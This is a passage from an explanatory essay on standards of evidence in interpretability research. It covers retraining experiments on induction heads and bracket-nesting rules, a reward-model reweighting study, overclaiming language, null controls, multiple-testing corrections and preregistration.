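This is better evidence than a map, because Wang and Murfet predicted the direction of the effect and measured it through attention, which doesn't depend on susceptibilities. It shows that the axis picks out tokens that induction heads need in order to form, but not that susceptibilities are needed to find them. None of the four settings removes every repeated pair of tokens, which might work as well. Removing those pairs would take almost no computation, while computing the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much as training the model.

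The intervention wasn't completely specific either. With a weight of 0, susceptibilities for numbers, opening brackets and parts of words also changed somewhat, and the loss on ordinary text was the highest of the four settings.

### Two rules for brackets

In the induction experiment, the training data controlled whether a known structure formed. Wang and Murfet also tried to control which of two algorithms a network learns. They used a task from earlier work in which a small transformer classifies strings of round brackets as correctly nested, such as "(())", or not, such as "))((".

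The training data leave out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is wrongly nested. A network can therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting the two kinds of bracket. Testing it on the excluded strings shows which rule it learned. A network that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

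According to singular learning theory, Bayesian sampling is more likely to find the simpler of two solutions with the same loss. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures complexity. Near a solution, the weight settings with loss within ε of the solution's loss occupy some volume. When ε halves, this volume halves λ times, in the limit of small ε. A low λ means that many changes to the weights barely raise the loss. With n training examples, the odds favour the simpler solution by a factor of roughly n raised to the difference in λ. For the 200,000 examples here, a difference of 0.5 would give odds of about 450 to 1.

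Wang and Murfet measured how giving more weight to each of 1,024 strings would change λ for networks that had learned each rule. The strings with the largest differences suggested two recipes:

- "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". These should make the nesting rule more complex and so favour counting.
- "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))()". These should make the counting rule more complex and so favour nesting.

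They generated many strings of each type, replaced some of the incorrect strings in the training data with them, and trained 100 networks on each version of the data. They also measured λ on the new data for 15 existing networks.

| Training data | Predicted change in complexity | Measured change | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Nesting becomes more complex | Nesting becomes more complex, counting hardly changes | 0.004 |
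| More "almost equal" strings | Counting becomes more complex | Both become simpler, nesting by more | 0.497 |

The "almost nested" strings worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The "almost equal" strings also moved the networks in the intended direction, but λ didn't change as predicted. The strings were supposed to make counting more complex but made nesting simpler instead. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes were too large for an approximation that assumes tiny changes. This is plausible, since they had replaced 67,100 of the 100,000 incorrect strings.

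Judged by accuracy alone, both experiments appear to confirm the theory. Measuring the quantity that was supposed to cause the effect showed that the second did not. Retraining tests should measure the proposed cause whenever possible, because the predicted result can occur for a reason other than the one the theory gives.

A simpler explanation might account for both results. In "(())))", the nesting goes wrong only near the end, while in "))()" it goes wrong at the first bracket. Perhaps the first kind of string is hard to reject by checking nesting and the second kind is easy, so each pushes training towards the rule that handles it better. One could test this with strings whose nesting errors are easier to spot but which, according to the susceptibilities, should favour counting.

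The experiment also shows why the number of training runs matters. On the original data, most networks learned to count and some learned to check nesting, so the mean of 0.310 doesn't describe a typical network. If only two or three networks had been trained on each dataset, chance could have hidden the change from 0.310 to 0.497 or produced a similar change by itself.

### Stunting one fin and growing another

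Wang and Murfet also changed the spacing fin without using susceptibilities to choose the data. To stunt the fin, they replaced every run of consecutive spaces in the training text with a single space, and every run of spaces leading into newlines with a single newline. In the retrained model, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread out near the tail of the map. This model did slightly worse than the original on ordinary text but about equally well on text without the long runs, so the loss in performance seems to be limited to those runs.

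To grow a fin for closing curly brackets, one experiment replaced each "}" in the training text, with probability one half, with a run of 1 to 50 of them. A new fin grew out of the head of the map, with its points ordered by the number of preceding brackets.

These results show that the fins depend on long runs in the training text, and that adding such runs can create a fin. They don't show that the model counts. Without long runs, training doesn't push a model to count them, copy from them, or become more certain as they get longer, so removing them can't distinguish between these explanations.

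The model with the bracket fin would be a good one to test for counting, because the artificial runs never exceed 50. If a single "}" in the original text became a run, the probability that another bracket follows is 40/41, or about 98%, after the 10th bracket, 50% after the 49th, and zero after the 50th. A model that counts accurately should predict this drop, unlike one that only copies.

### A side effect traced to 2,112 examples

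*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) applied the method to a much larger model, a reward model with 9 billion weights. Reward models score answers, and developers use them to train chatbots. They often prefer long, heavily formatted answers. The benchmark RM-Bench measures this preference with "hard" pairs, where the wrong answer is longer or more formatted, and "easy" pairs, where the right answer is.

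They computed weights for 74,508 training pairs that should raise the loss on easy pairs and lower it on hard ones. Over five training runs, accuracy on hard pairs rose by an average of 14.2 percentage points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on easy pairs fell by 14.0 points and overall accuracy barely changed. Reweighting by length alone did much worse, so the susceptibilities added useful information beyond length. However, the target and the main test came from the same benchmark.

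Training with the new weights also unintentionally lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy pairs where the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. The researchers suspected the cause was 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen one was more than twice as long. The new weights averaged 0.27 on these pairs, compared with 0.97 overall. To test this, the researchers set the weights of these pairs back to 1 and retrained the model. The drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the improvement on hard pairs remained.

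This is a good use of a data intervention because the hypothesis was about particular examples and the retraining could have refuted it. Resetting another 2,112 pairs with similarly low weights would strengthen the test by showing whether the original pairs in particular were responsible.

The success doesn't confirm the linear theory, because the changes were far too large for the theory to apply. The researchers take only a direction from the theory and treat that direction's usefulness at this strength as an empirical finding. The method gave 5.3% of the pairs negative weights, and for these the researchers swapped the right and wrong answers.

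Training other models with the same weights, without recalculating them, also raised accuracy on hard pairs. The gain was 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, but only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. Within a family, the weights seem to capture something about the data that doesn't depend on one network's circuits. That makes them more useful for training but less informative about mechanism.

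### What retraining can't show

Retraining can show which data a structure needs in order to form, but because it produces a new network, it can't show how the original network computes its answers. Similarly, children who never hear French don't learn to speak it, but we can't infer from this which parts of a French speaker's brain produce the language.

The new network may not use the same method as the original. In the bracket task, networks trained on the same data learned different rules. If removing some examples changes the result, the remaining examples may have led the new network to a solution that the original never used. Fine-tuning the original network briefly would keep it closer to the solution under study, but would provide less evidence about how that solution first arose.

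Changing the training data also has broad effects, because every example affects many weights and removing a pattern from the text can affect several structures that depend on it. The weight of 0 that prevented induction heads also changed how the model responded to numbers and parts of words.

In the coat and animal example, we could train several copies of Inception-v1 without any furry coats and compare their losses on furry animals and on recently clipped ones. If the loss consistently rose more on the furry animals across the copies, this would show that training on furry coats affects how the network learns furry animals. The reason might be a shared fur detector, or only the shared output weight from the earlier example. We would still have to ablate and patch components in the original network to tell which.

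## Standards of evidence for exploratory and confirmatory claims

A matched control, a retrained network and an ablation each support a different statement about the fur coat and the animal. Problems arise when a researcher has evidence for one statement but publishes another. The table lists five claims, roughly in order of how much they imply about the inside of the network, with the minimum evidence needed to justify each.

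| Claim | Least evidence | Wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs covary | R stays clearly above zero in separate sets of walks, at stated values of β and γ | "At these settings, the losses on the coat and the animal rise and fall together" |
| The map predicts behaviour | A prediction made in advance comes true on inputs or models that played no part in the map, and beats a simple baseline | "For photographs like these, the map predicts which ones the model gets wrong" |
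| Reweighting the data has an effect | Several training runs with the change and several without, plus a control change of the same size | "Training on fewer furry coats raises the loss on furry animals" |
| A component matters | Ablating it harms these inputs more than matched ones, and more than ablating random components does | "Ablating these neurons raises the loss on both photographs" |
| The inputs share a mechanism | Ablating the same components harms both inputs, swapping activations changes the output as the hypothesis predicted, and both results hold on new inputs | "Inception-v1 uses these neurons to register fur in both photographs, though there may be a second route" |

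The order is only rough, because a researcher can show that a component matters without drawing a map or retraining anything. But a claim about a shared mechanism requires evidence that its components matter.

Confirming an explanation also requires more than matching the model's outputs. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. An explanation based on a fur detector could predict every label correctly and still be wrong about the middle layers.

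### Verbs that claim too much

Joshi and colleagues sorted the terms used in interpretability papers by the evidence they require. "Correlates with" and "predicts" require only an association, while "causally affects" and "mediates" require an intervention. "Encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" make a stronger claim, because they suggest that the researcher has found the only thing responsible.

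They then compared the verbs in 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods used to support them. In 53.5% of the claims they could score, a reader might take the wording to mean more than the method supports. In a typical case, a paper used activation patching and reported finding "the circuit". The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the mismatch.

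The 53.5% figure is a rough estimate. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 made the main set of judgements, with human oversight. When seven language models repeated the task from a fixed prompt, their rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%, and their agreement about the strength of the wording fell short of the standard the researchers had set in advance. Joshi and colleagues stress that they measured how a reader might understand the wording, and that the underlying findings may be sound.

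The paper's coding rules put "encodes" in the strongest group, but its closing checklist gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. Since even specialists in causal language classify the verb inconsistently, it's safer to report the operation and the result, as in "ablating these neurons raised the loss by 0.7".

### What was the question?

Joshi and colleagues want each claim to specify three things, which are easy to fill in for the coat and the animal:

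- **The estimand** is the exact quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it perfectly. For the loss kernel, it is R under the probe distribution with nβ = 20 and γ = 4,000. For a shared component, it could be the shared harm from ablating S, the suspected group of neurons.
- **The intervention class** is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about. The kernel involves random changes to all the weights at once, while shared harm involves ablations of S.
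- **The equivalence class** is, as before, the set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. For a researcher who knows only R, it includes both of the earlier toy networks with an R of 0.8.

A quantity is identifiable if every hypothesis that fits the evidence gives it the same value. Shared harm is not identifiable from R, because it can differ between those two toy networks. A million more draws would improve the estimate of R but would not help us choose between the networks.

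### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals predicted the emotions in the photographs. The analysis had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) collects similar results from neural networks. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to a classifier, can look just as plausible with randomised weights. Sparse autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in untrained language models. Some causal methods for matching an algorithm to a network's parts also succeed on random networks. The loss kernel produced a similar result when SGLD recovered labels from an untrained network.

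As a remedy, they propose running the same analysis on B randomised networks and computing

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

If a trained network is compared with 20 random ones, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048. Adam and colleagues compared their trained Inception-v1 with a single untrained one, so their smallest possible p was 1/2. This hardly matters in their case because the two maps looked so different, but one random network wouldn't be enough to establish a small difference in lift.

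Méloux and colleagues tried the test on BERT, a 2018 language model, using probes trained to tell from its activations whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing on every layer, but no layer passed the test when the researchers compared them with probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers passed. Probes can do well on the randomised copies because the words themselves carry much of this information, and random layers preserve enough of it for a probe to find.

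The right null control depends on the claim. Comparing a trained Inception-v1 with an untrained one can't show whether the agreement with WordNet comes from the labels or would result from learning anything at all about the photographs. A network trained on shuffled labels would be a better control for this question, although it might learn unusual features to memorise the labels.

### Explanations as estimates

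Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, like an average height calculated from a sample. The researcher chooses which kinds of explanation to consider, how to score their errors, and which questions to ask about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation were zero. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions.

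This framing separates four problems that people often group together as "fragility". The estimate may change with the random seed or the sample of inputs. Even the best explanation may fit badly. The researcher may have measured something other than what she claims. Several incompatible explanations may also fit equally well, which Méloux and colleagues consider the deepest problem.

In a small example, the input X is 0 or 1. Components A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. A researcher proposes three circuits: A alone, B alone, and both together. For each circuit, she sets everything outside it to zero.

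| Test | Network's output | A alone | B alone | A and B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, but A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, but B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits reproduce the network's normal behaviour, and no amount of extra data on X will distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A and B tied. Only setting the components by hand shows that the network uses both. Until somebody does that, researchers can correctly report only that either route would be enough.

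Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to report uncertainty, null controls and the scope of the claim, including any alternatives not ruled out. For the ImageNet kernel, the uncertainty would be very easy to estimate. Adam and colleagues could resample their 15 walks with replacement, recompute R for the coat and the animal each time, and report the range.

### Testing 510 clusters

The salmon's problem returns when somebody tests a whole map. Gordon and colleagues found 510 clusters in Pythia-14M. Suppose that 10% of them, or 51, reflect a real shared mechanism, and that an ablation test detects a real one 80% of the time. (Statisticians call this 80% the test's power.) With the usual threshold of 5%, the test also passes 5% of the other 459 clusters by luck:

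- real clusters that pass: 51 × 0.80 = 40.8
- false positives: 459 × 0.05 = 22.95
- false share: 22.95 / (40.8 + 22.95) = 36%

So more than a third of the "discovered" mechanisms wouldn't exist, even though every test used the conventional threshold.

The 10% is a guess, and the share of positives that are false depends heavily on it. That share would be about 6% if half the clusters were real and 86% if only 1% were. Choosing stable clusters with good matched controls therefore saves time and also lowers the share of false positives, because it raises the share of real mechanisms among the clusters tested.

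Several methods reduce the false share. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0001 here and keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × k/510, then accepts the results with the k smallest p-values. A researcher can also keep the 5% threshold and repeat the test on new data for the clusters that pass.

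The figures below assume a one-sided test with bell-shaped errors and equally strong effects in all the real clusters.

| Procedure | Real clusters found, out of 51 | False positives | False share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test at 5% | 41 | 23 | 36% |
| Bonferroni | 6 | 0.05 | 1% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% | 17 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Test at 5%, then repeat on new data | 33 | 1.1 | 3% |

Repeating the test works best here, and it adds only 64 tests to the original 510. It also suits ablation, where researchers often calculate the p-value by comparing a cluster with random groups of components. They need at least 19 random groups per cluster to reach a p-value of 5%, but at least 10,199 to reach the Bonferroni threshold.

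But repeating the test on new data only guards against chance results. If a cluster passes because all its tokens depend on the same output weights, it will pass again. The control inputs have to rule out that explanation.

### Holding data back

The new data must not include any data used to form the hypothesis. If we choose S because ablating it most hurts performance on 30 fur coat photographs, the effect on those 30 will overstate the effect on others. The kernel used 10,000 of the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which leaves 40,000 for a fair test. They remain a fair test only if nobody adjusts S after seeing the results.

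Testing a network on new photographs supports a claim only about how that network responds to new photographs. A claim about networks trained like Inception-v1 would require testing several such networks, trained from different starting weights, and a claim about image classifiers in general would also require testing other architectures.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which studies how networks represent fluids, describes an unusually strict way of fixing a plan before testing. In two of its studies, the program that loaded the test data would not open it until the researchers had committed their plan to the project's records and left it unmodified. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of every network they planned to score, so nobody could swap in a better one afterwards.

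### Writing the prediction down first

A researcher can still try many analyses on held-out data. She might ablate with zeros, averages or activations from other photographs, in any of four layers, and measure either the loss or the accuracy. That makes 24 possible analyses. If they were independent and there were no real effect, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The analyses overlap, so the true chance would be lower, but still well above 5%.

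Preregistration means publishing a dated hypothesis and analysis plan before seeing the data. Readers can then tell whether a researcher ran one analysis or picked the best of 24. It also exposes HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) warns that presenting an exploratory finding as confirmatory leads to overconfidence, even when no one intends to deceive.

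A few interpretability studies already preregister their predictions, and the failed predictions are informative. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) tested a preregistered geometric prediction about sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma, a family of Google language models, and found the reverse. Without the registration, the paper could easily have presented the reversal as its original hypothesis.

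*Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of which rules language models keep during training, lists every registered prediction as passed, failed or unscoreable. The researchers had named seven results that would refute parts of their account, and two of them occurred. Another did not occur, but part of its test was unscoreable because a measuring tool had passed its own check in only one of three training runs.

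Registration also has to cover the work done before it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes a template in which researchers disclose how many prompts they tried and which models they used in pilot tests. The worry is that experiments with AI agents are so cheap that people can run hundreds and publish one. A registration for a loss kernel should likewise list the values of γ that the researcher has already tried.

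As with the fluffy slippers, though, a preregistered correlation is still only a correlation.

### When a correlation is enough

Some uses need only a correlation. In Adam and colleagues' experiment with 1,000 mislabelled photographs, the variance of each photograph's loss separated the wrong labels from the right ones with an AUC of 0.958. Finding the wrong labels this way doesn't require knowing how the network memorises them, because a person can check each flagged photograph against its label.

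Even with that AUC, most of the flagged photographs would be correctly labelled. The AUC roughly allows a threshold that catches 90% of the wrong labels while flagging 10% of the right ones. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, so this threshold would flag 900 of the 1,000 wrong labels and about 128,000 right ones. One flagged photograph in 143 would have a planted error, compared with one in 1,280 picked at random, which would still save time for somebody cleaning a dataset.

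Adam and colleagues don't report how well a simpler score would do, such as the photograph's loss early in training, so we don't know whether the sampling is worth the extra computation. The result is also about the variance of one photograph's loss, not the correlation between two photographs' losses, so it isn't evidence for R.

Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, found that they could predict a small model's behaviour on new kinds of input just by observing its attention patterns. They presented this as a challenge to the idea that only causal intervention can explain a model. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) report the full experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

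They trained 270 small transformers on the bracket task from the previous section, where a model can learn either to check the nesting or to count. All the models scored at least 99% on familiar strings. The researchers looked at how each model's attention heads behaved on those strings to predict which rule the model would follow on new ones.

Some heads separate the positions where the nesting has gone wrong from the rest. These are the positions where more brackets have closed than opened so far, such as the first three in "))((". Models with at least one such head were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings. One-layer models had no such heads and never learned to check nesting.

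The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models with heads that consistently attend to nesting errors got worse at rejecting wrongly nested strings, as expected. But most of the predictive heads were of another type, whose attention also depends on how the string ends. Removing the patterns made models with these heads better at rejecting wrongly nested strings. So across the 270 models, these heads predicted that a model followed the nesting rule, even though they interfered with the rule inside each model.

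In 79 models that turned sentences into questions, an attention pattern predicted which grammatical rule a model would use, but ablating the pattern changed almost nothing. This is good evidence that a pattern can predict behaviour without causing it.

The experiment also counts against relying on ablation alone. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24. A researcher who ablated these heads only on familiar strings would probably have concluded that they don't matter.

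### Where prediction runs out

Li and colleagues could learn what a pattern predicts because they had 270 models and could find out which rule each one followed. A researcher with one large model has no such collection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may be harder to apply to larger models and more realistic tasks.

Correlations that predict a model's behaviour are also a poor guide to changing it. An engineer who wanted a model to check brackets more carefully might strengthen the heads that correlate with the nesting rule, but strengthening most of them would probably make the model worse. Anyone who tries to remove a behaviour by editing the components that correlate with it runs the same risk.

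A pattern can also stop predicting when the inputs change. Some of the one-layer models judged new strings by their first bracket alone. They couldn't have used that rule on familiar strings without misjudging many of them, so a map drawn from losses on familiar strings might not show it. Knowing the mechanism may help. Li and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who predicted a language model's errors on unfamiliar inputs better from features that cause its answers than from features that don't.

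Some researchers would rather judge interpretability by its success on practical tasks than by whether it identifies mechanisms. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task supports a wider claim only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail in real use. Méloux and colleagues add that a practical benchmark without a null control can still produce spurious findings, which they call "dead salmons".

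Whether a claim needs evidence of a mechanism depends on how it will be used. Correlations can be enough for finding wrong labels, flagging strange inputs for a person to review and searching for related photographs, because mistakes in these tasks are easy to find. Editing a component or promising that a model will behave well in untested situations requires evidence of a mechanism.

### How strict to be

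These requirements take time, and the study of loss kernels is only about a year old. Nobody knew to look for the spacing fin before Wang and colleagues saw it on a map, so a rule that every study must start with a hypothesis would have prevented its discovery. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that preregistration can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress. It still recommends that AI conferences and journals require preregistration, which they didn't at the time.

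Neither position paper requires anything like that for exploration. Méloux and colleagues say their framework is "not meant for exploratory work", and Joshi and colleagues say their checklist is not meant to discourage such work. Many of the checks also take little computation. Randomising one part of a network requires no retraining, and 20 null controls are enough for a 5% threshold.

Labelling results takes even less work. *Readable Is Not Steerable* marks each result as confirmatory, exploratory or post hoc, where post hoc means that the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the results it concerns. Researchers can then explore freely, as long as readers can tell which results are exploratory. This answers most of the objection about slowing the field down.

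Labeling claims as exploratory or confirmatory doesn't fully solve the problem, because the labels get lost. Keenan and colleagues cited the arithmetic test as evidence for more than Adam and colleagues had said it could show, and the claims in the abstract of the paper on the spacing fin go beyond those in its text. A caveat in the limitations section does little good if people quote a sentence that omits it.

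Labelling a claim as exploratory doesn't test it. If every paper is honestly exploratory, the field accumulates interesting maps but no confirmed mechanisms. It would make more sense to require confirmatory evidence from anyone who wants to rely on a claim, for instance to edit a model or to argue that it is safe to release, than to require preregistration for all studies, which seems too blunt.

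Researchers who publish maps can make that later work much easier by reporting how many clusters they examined and which settings they tried, and by releasing the loss on every input at every draw. With those losses, someone else could check R for the coat and the animal in an afternoon, then move on to the ablation.
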